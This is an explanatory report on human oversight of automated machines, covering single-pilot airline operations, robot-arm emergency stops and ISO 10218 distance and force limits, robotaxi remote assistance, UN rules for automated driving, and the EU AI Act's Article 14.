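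Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. In the resulting *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. They concluded that equal safety could not currently be demonstrated.

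A second pilot does several things that are hard to replace. In an earlier simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Sensors that track eyes or heart rate are not yet as dependable, especially if the pilot is confused rather than unconscious. A second pilot also catches mistakes. In one of the A350 scenarios, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot had returned. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the experiments assumed that a pilot would be alone for 150 minutes and healthy pilots need a break about every two hours.

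A second pilot who has to be woken is a slow backup, because grogginess after sleep can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or helping with decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants had difficulty following it, and several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic. The experiments found no effect of grogginess on performance, though one had few participants.

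The study does not show that the proposal is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could assess how well the systems would compensate for an absent pilot. But the burden of proof is on those who want to remove a safeguard, and EASA now wants the benefit of new cockpit technology proven with two pilots on duty first. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency has also moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

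### What an emergency-stop button can do

A pilot faces the same danger as the passengers. In a factory, the person supervising a robot may be at a screen across the hall, while a worker loading parts beside the arm is the one in danger. That worker may not know what the robot will do next and may have both hands full.

Suppose a gripper moving at 1 metre a second is 40 cm from the worker's head. It will arrive in 0.4 seconds. If the worker takes one second to notice and hit the emergency stop, and the arm then slows evenly to a halt in 0.3 seconds, the gripper would need 1.15 metres to stop, so it would hit the worker even though the button works as designed. A supervisor across the hall would probably react more slowly than the worker.

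A robot arm's emergency stop button is useful when a hazard develops slowly, for example if a part is working loose or a colleague sees someone walking towards the arm. It can also prevent a second blow. But it may not free a worker whom the arm has pinned against a table, because the brakes hold the arm in place. Somebody has to release the brakes or move the arm by other means.

For these reasons, safety standards treat an emergency stop as an addition to guards and sensors, not a replacement for them. This agrees with Bainbridge's advice on failures that leave only seconds to respond. A light beam that stops the arm when someone steps into the arm's reach works even if nobody is paying attention.

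### One person and many machines

Robotaxi companies employ people to help cars from a distance, but most of these people do not drive them. SAE International calls this work remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. For example, a robotaxi may stop at a fallen branch and request permission to cross the centre line. An assistant looks through the car's cameras and approves a path, but the car still detects oncoming traffic and controls when it proceeds. If the connection fails, the car can stay where it is. A remote driver needs a dependable connection throughout and can handle only one car at a time.

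One person can therefore advise many more cars than they can drive. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Cruise said in 2023 that it had one for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. The December 2023 guidelines from China's transport ministry call for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. These ratios are not directly comparable, because the jobs differ.

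A ratio also means little without the rate at which cars need help. If each car needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others, an assistant with 20 cars will have two or more needing help at once about 12% of the time. Ten assistants sharing 200 cars have the same ratio, but requests will outnumber assistants only about 4% of the time.

That calculation doesn't hold when many cars have the same problem at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from an assistant. According to Waymo, the surge of requests caused delays, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Staffing that is ample on an ordinary day may be far too low in an emergency, when fire engines also need clear streets.

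US rules allow a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. Delivery companies use these waivers to assign several drones to one pilot. The FAA's August 2025 proposal for flights beyond the pilot's view would place responsibility mainly on the company rather than an individual pilot.

The safety record of remotely flown aircraft gives some reason for caution. *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems* (Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues) cites older figures of 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for large drones in the United States, compared with about one for aircraft with a crew on board. Badly designed ground controls were among the leading causes. These figures predate today's delivery fleets and do not isolate the effect of supervising several aircraft. But the paper also stresses that remote staff need time to understand a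 situation before they act. Someone who switches between machines has to do this again each time.

### Which parts of an oversight rule can be general?

The entries on time are rough, because they depend on the failure as well as the machine.

| Person | Time available | Training and licensing | Machines per person | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of an automated car | Often 2 to 10 seconds | Ordinary driving licence | One | The driver, passengers and other road users |
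| Remote assistant for robotaxis | Seconds to minutes, if the car can wait safely | Company training; legal requirements vary | About 43 at Waymo | Passengers and other road users |
| Airline pilot | Seconds near the ground, often minutes or more in cruise | Professional licence, training on the aircraft type, regular simulator checks | Two pilots share one aircraft | Pilots, cabin crew, passengers and people below |
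| Drone pilot | Seconds to minutes | Remote pilot certificate under US small-drone rules | One, or several with a waiver | Mainly people below and other aircraft |
| Worker beside a robot arm | Often less than a second | Instruction from the employer, usually no licence | Varies | The worker |

One condition applies to all five. Human intervention can prevent harm only if

waiting time + time to notice + time to decide + time to act + the machine's response time < time until the harm.

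In Tempe, the operator noticed the danger too late. The Lion Air crew noticed within seconds that something was wrong but could not work out the cause. A robotaxi's passengers may have to wait for an assistant to become available, and a robot arm may reach the worker before it can stop.

A general rule could therefore require companies to state which human interventions they rely on and to show that the people they employ or sell to can perform them in time. Tests would have to include realistic distractions and every alarm the failure would set off. Companies would also have to plan for a person not responding. A company without this evidence could not count human intervention as a safeguard in its safety assessment. The same wording would work for an airliner and a robot arm, and would have required Uber to justify its reliance on one operator and Boeing to justify its estimate of pilots'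 reactions.

The rest depends on the quantities in the table. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't set values for any of these quantities. A regulator still has to decide how many seconds are enough for a supervisor to respond, how often supervisors must practise and whether a person should be the safeguard at all. Remote assistants are not exposed to the physical danger, so their employer has more reason to monitor response times and staffing. A worker beside a robot needs protection that works without a supervisor.

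A fixed limit on how many machines one person may supervise would be a poor general rule, because an assistant advising 43 cars that can wait safely may have an easier job than an operator in a single car who has two seconds to brake.

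## How do industrial robot standards turn general rules into numerical limits?

A worker who has less than a second to get away from a robot arm needs protection built into the installation. Somebody has to decide how close the arm may come to a person at full speed and how hard it may press if it touches one. Machinery standards produce these numbers in three tiers, which ISO (2021) explains in a guide for designers:

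- Type A standards give principles for all machinery. ISO 12100 fills this role.
- Type B standards cover one safety matter, such as safe distances or surface temperatures, or one kind of safeguard found on many machines.
- Type C standards cover one kind of machine. ISO 10218 is the type C standard for industrial robots. Its first part is for robot manufacturers and its second is for integrators, the companies that install a robot for a particular job.

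Under ISO 12100, the designer defines the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards, estimates each risk and decides whether it is tolerable. If it isn't, the designer first tries to remove the hazard, then adds guards or sensors, and relies on warnings only for the risk that remains.

If a type C standard conflicts with a type A or B standard, type C prevails for machines built to it. ISO allows this because machinery varies so widely. For machines, parts or hazards that no type C standard covers, the designer follows ISO 12100 with help from type B standards.

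Machinery standards use both general and specific safety rules. A specific rule takes precedence where experts have written one, and the general rule covers everything else. One drawback is that an old specific rule can override a newer general one, and ISO 10218 went 14 years between its last two editions. This order of precedence also applies only to machinery, where one family of committees writes all three tiers.

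### From a legal duty to a distance

EU machinery law requires manufacturers to deal with "risks related to moving parts". BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the second part of ISO 10218, matches that duty to seven parts of the standard, including those on safeguards, grippers and work shared with people. For a robot without a fence, the duty becomes a number in these steps:

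| Source | What it adds |
|---|---|
| EU Machinery Directive | A duty to protect people from moving parts |
| ISO 12100 (type A) | A procedure for finding out who could be hit and reducing the risk |
| ISO 13855 (type B) | An assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s |
| ISO 13849-1 (type B) | A grade for how dependable the stopping function must be |
| ISO 10218-2 (type C) | A formula for the distance between person and robot |
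| The integrator | The robot's speed and stopping time, and so a distance in metres |

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. The required level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. Engineers may instead use IEC 62061, which applies the safety integrity levels (SIL) of IEC 61508 to machinery. Most robot safety functions need PL d or SIL 2.

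### Keeping people at a distance

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in a study of deep learning for robot safety, give the formula for the smallest permissible distance:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a gripper moves towards a person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows evenly to a halt in 0.3 seconds. The values for C and Zd are illustrative.

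| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks before the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| C | How far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.05 m |
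| Zr | Error in the robot's own position | Typically 0.1 mm | 0.00 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.14 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance. Every extra 0.1 seconds of sensor reaction time adds 26 cm, so a slower sensor requires more floor space.

Engineers can also rearrange the formula, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does, to find how fast a robot may move at a given distance from a person. If the arm always brakes at the same rate, it may move at 1 m/s when the person is 1.14 m away and at 0.5 m/s when they are 0.74 m away. Bricher and Müller use a human speed of 2 m/s for distances below 0.5 m, so this arm would have to be still by the time the person was 0.45 m away.

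*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that factories usually use a simpler version, surrounding the robot with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when somebody crosses it. A robot can keep working while someone is about 20 cm away in research systems that track people continuously and calculate everywhere the person and the robot could get to.

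The walking speed is probably the least reliable number, because a worker may run or stumble towards the robot. An integrator who expects this can assume a higher human speed, but at 3 m/s the example distance would grow to 1.7 metres.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

Some jobs require people and robots to work closer together than any useful separation distance allows. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to cause more than the onset of pain. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, lists force and pressure limits for 29 places on the body. It distinguishes impacts, where the body part can move away, from contacts that trap it.

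A force limit becomes a speed limit through a simple model in which the person's tissue acts as a spring. If F is the greatest permitted force, k the stiffness of the tissue and m the combined effective mass of robot and body part, then

v = F / √(km), where 1/m = 1/(robot's mass) + 1/(body part's mass).

If the contact force is limited to 200 N, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg may hit a hand at up to about 1.2 m/s, assuming the hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 50 N/mm. For a chest with an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, the speed limit is about 0.45 m/s. The chest is softer than the hand, but its limit is lower because it is heavier and moves away less easily on impact. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why the speed limit depends on which part of the body the robot could hit.

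The evidence for these limits is uneven. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) explains that some of the pressure limits come from a study in which researchers pressed a small metal block against 100 people. The limits for blunt contacts were estimates from earlier publications, and ISO/TS 15066 treated them as preliminary.

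Behrens and colleagues therefore tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. To imitate trapping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a rod into the person's skin at 1 mm a second. The person held a switch and, at the first slight pain, pressed it further to make the rod spring back. To imitate impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the person repeatedly, a little faster each time, until they reported pain. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before a blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves nearby.

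Behrens and colleagues found that men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body. A limit therefore depends on who works beside the robot and what share of them it should protect. Results from other experiments differ from the official values. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, although the most people could bear was above them. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a study of 37 people, attributes considerable differences between studies to different test conditions.

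Both studies summarise their results with the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, the force at which three-quarters of the participants would already have felt pain. A company therefore cannot promise painless contact on the basis of such a limit. The participants would not necessarily be injured at that force, however, as the first study found minor bruising in only a few people even at the most they could bear.

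### What the 2025 edition changed

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. This was the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025).

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions clause by clause. In the part for manufacturers, the drafters cut the chapter on risk assessment from six paragraphs to one requirement to follow ISO 12100, and roughly tripled the length of the chapter on design. The robot standard now relies on ISO 12100 for general procedure and contains more technical detail of its own. Robot makers must now also assess cyber threats, since an intruder who changes a speed limit could injure someone.

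The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I robots have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 N and move no faster than 250 mm a second, and their safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. All other robots are in Class II, and their safety functions need PL d or SIL 2. The 2011 edition set PL d as the general requirement for every robot. Relaxing this for Class I is sensible because a small, slow arm can do less damage when its safety function fails.

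Most of ISO/TS 15066 is now in the second part of ISO 10218, which made the separation formula binding. The force and pressure limits are in an informative annex, which is not formally binding, but integrators who rely on them must measure contact forces and pressures. Hartmann and colleagues report that the values did not change. ISO had called these values preliminary in 2016, so they gained authority without better evidence.

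ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", explaining that only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the robot, its gripper, workpieces, program and surrounding equipment. The same arm might hand a worker a box of tissues or a hot metal bolt. The manufacturer can limit the arm's force in both cases, but cannot promise that contact with the bolt will be harmless.

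This change gives integrators more work. Their risk assessment must now consider 22 kinds of task, including software integration and disposal, up from 10. Hartmann and colleagues expect engineering costs to rise even for simple applications, which could discourage companies from removing fences. They also think leading manufacturers already meet many of the new requirements, having followed the drafts for years.

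### Arms on wheels

Under ISO's definition, an industrial robot may be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. Hartmann and colleagues' tables present this as an extension to mobile robots, but ISO 10218 covers the arm and excludes hazards from the platform's movement. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and the American R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, including those with arms.

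Checking the arm and the vehicle separately can miss hazards created by their combined motion. Suppose the arm in the earlier example reaches forward at 1 m/s while its platform drives in the same direction at 1 m/s and needs one second to stop. The gripper approaches at 2 m/s, and the person has more time to walk towards it before it stops. The separation distance rises from 1.14 to 2.86 metres. An integrator not covered by R15.08 has to work this out under ISO 12100, with help from type B standards.

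### Robots run by learned models

A conventional robot repeats a program that an integrator can inspect, while a robot controlled by a learned model may move differently each time. Like the guard at the chemical plant, a separate, conventional safety function can still limit the learned robot's speed and force and keep it a minimum distance from people.

These limits do not cover every case. A general-purpose robot might pick up a screwdriver by itself, and a force that is harmless through a padded gripper could cause a wound through the screwdriver's tip. The integrator validated an application with known tools and workpieces, and adding the screwdriver in effect makes it a different application. The integrator could restrict the robot to objects that somebody has assessed, but the robot would then lose much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

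Using a learned model as the safety function is harder still. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to recognise people and individual body parts in camera images, so that a robot could move faster when only less sensitive body parts were near. In a screwdriving task, this cut cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the system as a feasibility study that is not certified or ready for use.

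Each network's delay was measured for 300 seconds, and the longest delay was used. But ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 require the worst case, including hardware faults and communication delays, which a five-minute test may not reveal. The safety function must also detect people reliably enough for its required safety level. ISO 10218 relies on other standards to judge this, and the international specification on AI in functional safety is unfinished. In the EU, this gap falls mainly under machinery law because lawmakers have moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime.

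### Car parts in a warehouse

Robot makers may want to reuse sensors and computers that suppliers developed for cars. The machine still has to meet machinery standards, and an ISO 26262 certificate for one part does not show that it does. A3's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, an article from an American automation trade association, warns that ASIL, SIL and PL grades have no direct equivalents. Staff at a consultancy that helps companies make this transition wrote the article, but its reasons are sound. The grades are based on different assumptions about who is exposed, what protects them and how engineers measure faults.

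A3 gives the example of a laser sensor designed for machines that travel at up to 2 m/s, which would not suit a vehicle travelling at 67 m/s. At a braking rate of 4 m/s², the machine stops in 0.5 metres and the vehicle in about 560 metres. A car's sensor can also be unsuitable for a robot, because it might detect a pedestrian hundreds of metres away but miss a hand beside a gripper.

A supplier can reuse much of its work, including its records of requirements, failure analyses and tests. It then needs a gap analysis to find what evidence is missing for the new use, and it has to agree with the integrator on who will produce that evidence.

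### Outside the factory

ISO 10218 is written for workplaces where the public has restricted access or none, and where operators are working adults. It does not apply to medical robots, household products or service robots that the public can approach. It covers an arm that sorts samples in a laboratory, but not the same arm handing medicine to a patient. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots.

The American standards body ANSI notes that designers can use the safety principles of ISO 10218 for non-industrial robots. The numerical limits are harder to transfer, because researchers measured pain thresholds to protect workers, and a child may be more easily hurt. A child's head may also be at the height of an adult's hip, so a designer who calculated a safe speed for contact with the hip would have used the wrong body part.

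## What replaces the driver in the rules for driverless vehicles?

On public roads, anyone may be near the machine, including children, and no integrator has checked the site. Traffic law has dealt with this mainly by regulating the human driver, who must hold a licence, watch the road, obey police officers and answer for mistakes. The UN road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 define a driver as any person who drives a vehicle. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary, the conventions strongly presuppose a human driver but do not expressly require one. Vehicle standards that specify pedals, mirrors or a dashboard warning light also assume a human driver.

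An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active, but it takes over only some of the driver's jobs.

| The driver's job | Who or what does it when an ADS drives |
|---|---|
| Prove competence in a test | The manufacturer, by persuading an authority or assessor |
| Watch the road, steer and brake | The ADS |
| Obey officers and road closures | The ADS, sometimes with advice from a remote assistant |
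| Cope when something fails | The ADS, or a person who must be ready to take over |
| Explain a crash afterwards | A data recorder and the people who analyse it |
| Learn from mistakes | The manufacturer, through monitoring and software updates |
| Pay fines and face prosecution | Depends on the country or state |

Legal responsibility is the hardest of the driver's jobs to reassign, because software cannot pay a fine. Texas law makes the ADS the vehicle's operator, but the traffic ticket generally goes to the owner or the company authorised to run the service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, requires a named "authorised self-driving entity" to answer for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is then mostly immune from prosecution for how it drives. The British approach is closer to the tracing condition of meaningful human control, because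 it identifies the responsible party before anything goes wrong.

### Two sets of rules with the same content

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two parallel versions. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Most members approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. The GTR is a template, and each government decides whether and how to turn it into national law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

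Twelve parties, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU, voted for the GTR and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online index of UN vehicle papers. A government that later finds it cannot adopt the GTR would have to explain why to the forum in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

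Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and is unlikely to take effect before the end of January 2027. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

Both versions cover systems that do all the driving within stated conditions, from SAE Level 3 upwards. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

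### A careful driver as the yardstick

An automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers are to explain how they apply it, allowing for national differences, and the guidance treats no method as better than another. A British proposal from May 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, mentions two approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour.

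A reference driver is a model of a human driver that engineers use as a benchmark for the driverless car. Suppose the modelled driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car needs about 28 metres to stop, so if a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, it hits them at about 37 km/h. An automated driving system (ADS) that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes equally hard stops in under 17 metres. An ADS that reacted more slowly and hit the pedestrian at 37 km/h would still match the model.

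If the model reacts in half a second, its impact speed falls to about 11 km/h. The manufacturer chooses the reaction time, and that choice largely determines how demanding the benchmark is in this situation. The rules separately require an ADS to avoid collisions, but no car can avoid all of them, so somebody still has to decide which ones it should have avoided.

In a behaviour-based approach, engineers list what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside parked cars when children are nearby, and check whether the ADS does the same. This tests caution as well as reflexes, but only in the situations on the list.

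A careful human driver is an attractive standard because it covers cases nobody has written rules for. Such a driver brakes for a dog and ignores a moth without needing a definition of road users. In May 2026 an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of other road users should include animals. Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, as GlobalAutoRegs records.

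### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout the life of the ADS. Auditors examine the company's safety policy, who is responsible for what, and how the company trains staff and shares information about problems. The manufacturer also submits a safety case for the ADS itself. An approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, while under the GTR each country chooses who assesses it.

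Evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, because each has gaps. A simulator can run a million versions of a cyclist swerving, but those versions are only as realistic as the simulated cyclist. Late amendments to the GTR, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, require manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits.

After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor how it performs and report significant safety events. The vehicle also needs a data recorder that keeps images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. In *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a British lawyer expects these records to matter especially to insurers and enforcement authorities.

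Monitoring crashes alone would mean waiting for people to get hurt, so the European Commission has looked for earlier warning signs. It tested several on American driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead worked best. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, this measure would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. But the records come from human drivers, and an ADS that never follows too closely could look safe on this measure and still drive into a construction site.

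### Handing the wheel back to a person

The UN rules distinguish features that need a fallback user, who must take over on request, from features that do not. Before a handover, the ADS must judge whether the user is "suitably engaged". According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the clause, one criterion is that the user is looking at the area relevant to driving.

A camera can easily check where a driver is looking, but gaze is weak evidence that the driver is ready to drive. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, points out that a driver using assisted driving can look at the road while thinking about something else. The objection is stronger for someone who has just stopped watching a film.

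In autumn 2026 the council joined Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in proposing stricter rules, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. A person would count as engaged only if they could reach the controls and had responded properly to the handover. The car would switch off any entertainment that it had allowed because the ADS was driving, and would strengthen its warnings if the person did not react. If too little time remained for a safe handover, the car would have to stop by itself.

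Under the same proposals, the ADS would release the steering and brakes gradually and could take back control if the person was driving unsafely. A feature that needs no fallback user could begin a handover only after detecting that someone was available to drive. These rules would reverse the usual principle that a person can override the machine at any time. They make sense when a passenger wakes up and presses the wrong button, but they would be unacceptable for pilots, who must be able to disconnect automation that is responding wrongly to the situation. A driver may need to do so too, and if a car wrongly classified its driver as unfit, the driver would face the same kind of conflict that the 737 MAX crews had with MCAS.

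### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

Older standards use the term "minimal risk condition", which Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticised as ambiguous. The UN rules instead use "mitigated risk condition", which suggests only that the risk is lower than if the car had carried on. "Minimal" suggests that nothing safer was possible, which is hard to prove for a car stopped in a fast lane.

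Proposed guidance describes a car that has stopped completely and applied its parking brake, perhaps with its hazard lights on. It may be in its lane, on the hard shoulder, off the motorway or in a parking space. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition but not how or where.

SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that manufacturers need not report a stop in an unsafe place, because the rules do not define one (note on GlobalAutoRegs). A robotaxi that blocked a fire engine could therefore count as having handled its failure successfully. In July the drafters postponed deciding what to do when a car's stopping place contributes to a later collision.

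### Why regulators chose arguments over a driving test

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests. The European Union's reason, given in its earlier rules for driverless vehicles, was that automated driving is so complex that tests need support from the manufacturer's own documentation.

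A human driving test lasts less than an hour and works fairly well because the examiner can assume the candidate has spent years learning what children, dogs and police officers are. The examiner can't assume the same of an ADS, which may merge perfectly but never have encountered a horse. Manufacturers could also tune a system to pass any fixed set of tests.

Counting crashes takes too long to replace the test. Suppose careful drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse. Any major software change during that time would make the earlier miles less relevant, because a different system drove them.

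One objection is that a safety case is much harder to enforce than a numerical limit. An inspector can measure a car's braking distance and reject the car if it is too long. With a safety case, the manufacturer interprets the careful-driver standard, writes the argument and supplies most of the evidence, and the authority has to find any flaws. Members of the 1958 treaty recognise one another's approvals, so a weak review in one country can put the car on roads in another.

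Some of the drafting supports this objection. A British paper from September 2026 found requirements in Regulation No. 185 without matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. In July a proposal to revise the guidance on safety management replaced "effective communication channels" with "communication channels". Under the new wording, an auditor could confirm that a reporting hotline exists without checking whether anyone uses it. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both papers.

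Japan has asked the drafters of the rules to consider special provisions for systems in which one AI model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the cause of an accident. Manufacturers will also struggle to show that such a car will keep behaving well if they cannot explain why it has done so in the past.

Authorities can require track tests to check the manufacturer's claims, and can suspend or withdraw an approval after a bad report. The rules also include a few numbers, such as a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on fallback. China is writing more detailed national provisions based on the GTR. Detailed provisions seem better for anything a test can settle, since a safety case is useful mainly for situations that nobody can list in advance.

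### Police officers, closed roads and Waymo

Drivers also have to obey officials directing traffic, whose instructions take precedence over signs, signals and ordinary traffic rules under the 1968 convention. An officer can stop any car by raising a hand, with no connection to the car and no knowledge of how it works. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, normally give instructions by radio to identified aircraft, and a worker stops a robot arm with a button installed for that purpose. A driverless car has to recognise the officer, the gesture and the officer's authority from what its sensors detect.

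On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered an area closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

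Fortune also reports that, in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Anyone who wants to restrict the cars should take into account the injuries that human drivers would cause on the same trips.

The figure does not quite measure what the UN rules require, because it compares Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, including people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. A careful driver would need an injury-crash rate below 18% of that group's to beat Waymo's. The figure is also a poor measure of obedience to police, since a car that drives past a patrol car without hitting anything adds nothing to the crash count. The careful-driver standard is more useful here because careful drivers stop when the highway patrol blocks the road. The car did not, so it failed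 that standard even though nobody was hurt.

California responded by restricting a whole fleet, whereas an officer who tickets a human driver penalises one person. Restricting the fleet is reasonable when the cars share software and so may share the fault, but it makes each decision far more consequential.

Few rules cover this subject so far. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed chapters on work zones and emergency responders, with comments open until July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN drafters have listed for their next phase emergency vehicles and "road-safety agents", their term for people such as traffic officers.

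### Which requirements could leave the road?

The table sorts the main requirements by whether regulators of aircraft or robots could copy them.

| Requirement | Could they copy it? | What depends on driving |
|---|---|---|
| Audited safety management system | Yes | Nothing in the basic duty |
| Safety case | Yes | The claims and evidence |
| Stated limits for each simulation tool | Yes | Nothing in the basic duty |
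| Monitoring and reporting in service | Yes | Which events count |
| Data recorder | Yes | Seven seconds either side of an event may miss a fault that develops over an hour |
| Check that a person is ready before a handover | Yes | Where the person should be looking |
| Mitigated risk condition | Only as a general aim | A complete stop with the parking brake on |
| Obedience to traffic law and officials | No | Almost everything |
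| Safety of a competent and careful driver | No | The yardstick itself |

The requirements that transfer unchanged mostly concern the manufacturer. They would oblige an aircraft maker or a robot company to organise its work, justify its claims and report its failures, but they would not determine how safe the machine has to be. The rules for driverless vehicles set that level by comparison with a careful driver.

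Comparing a driverless vehicle with a human driver is practical because millions of people do the same job in the same places, and they crash often enough to provide useful statistics. Replacing "driver" with "pilot" would not be enough to adapt this test for aviation. Airliners already have a numerical target for catastrophic failures that does not depend on how well a pilot flies, and airline accidents are so rare that comparing automated and human crews could take decades. A robot arm has no obvious human equivalent, because people don't spend all day swinging steel grippers near a colleague's head, and robot standards use pain thresholds instead.

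## Can one AI law set human oversight rules for machinery, vehicles and aircraft?

A legislature can write one rule for every domain instead of waiting for regulators to copy one another. The European Union tried this in 2024 with its AI Act, which places the same requirements on every AI system it classes as high-risk. AI in a product counts as high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and that kind of product needs third-party assessment. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of these systems. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell there, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawmakers therefore meant it to apply to an American robot maker as well as a German one.

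### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 is mainly a design rule. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the legal enforcement of oversight, summarises what those people must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

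Overseers have to understand the system and also monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. A robotaxi's passengers can't reasonably do this, so the company has to give the job to its remote staff. For an AI tool in air traffic control, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the work among several groups. Experienced controllers keep testing the AI and look for errors that recur across sectors of airspace. Safety engineers trace the causes, and developers study logs of the recommendations that controllers accepted or rejected. Article 14 allows such a division but doesn't specify who has to know what.

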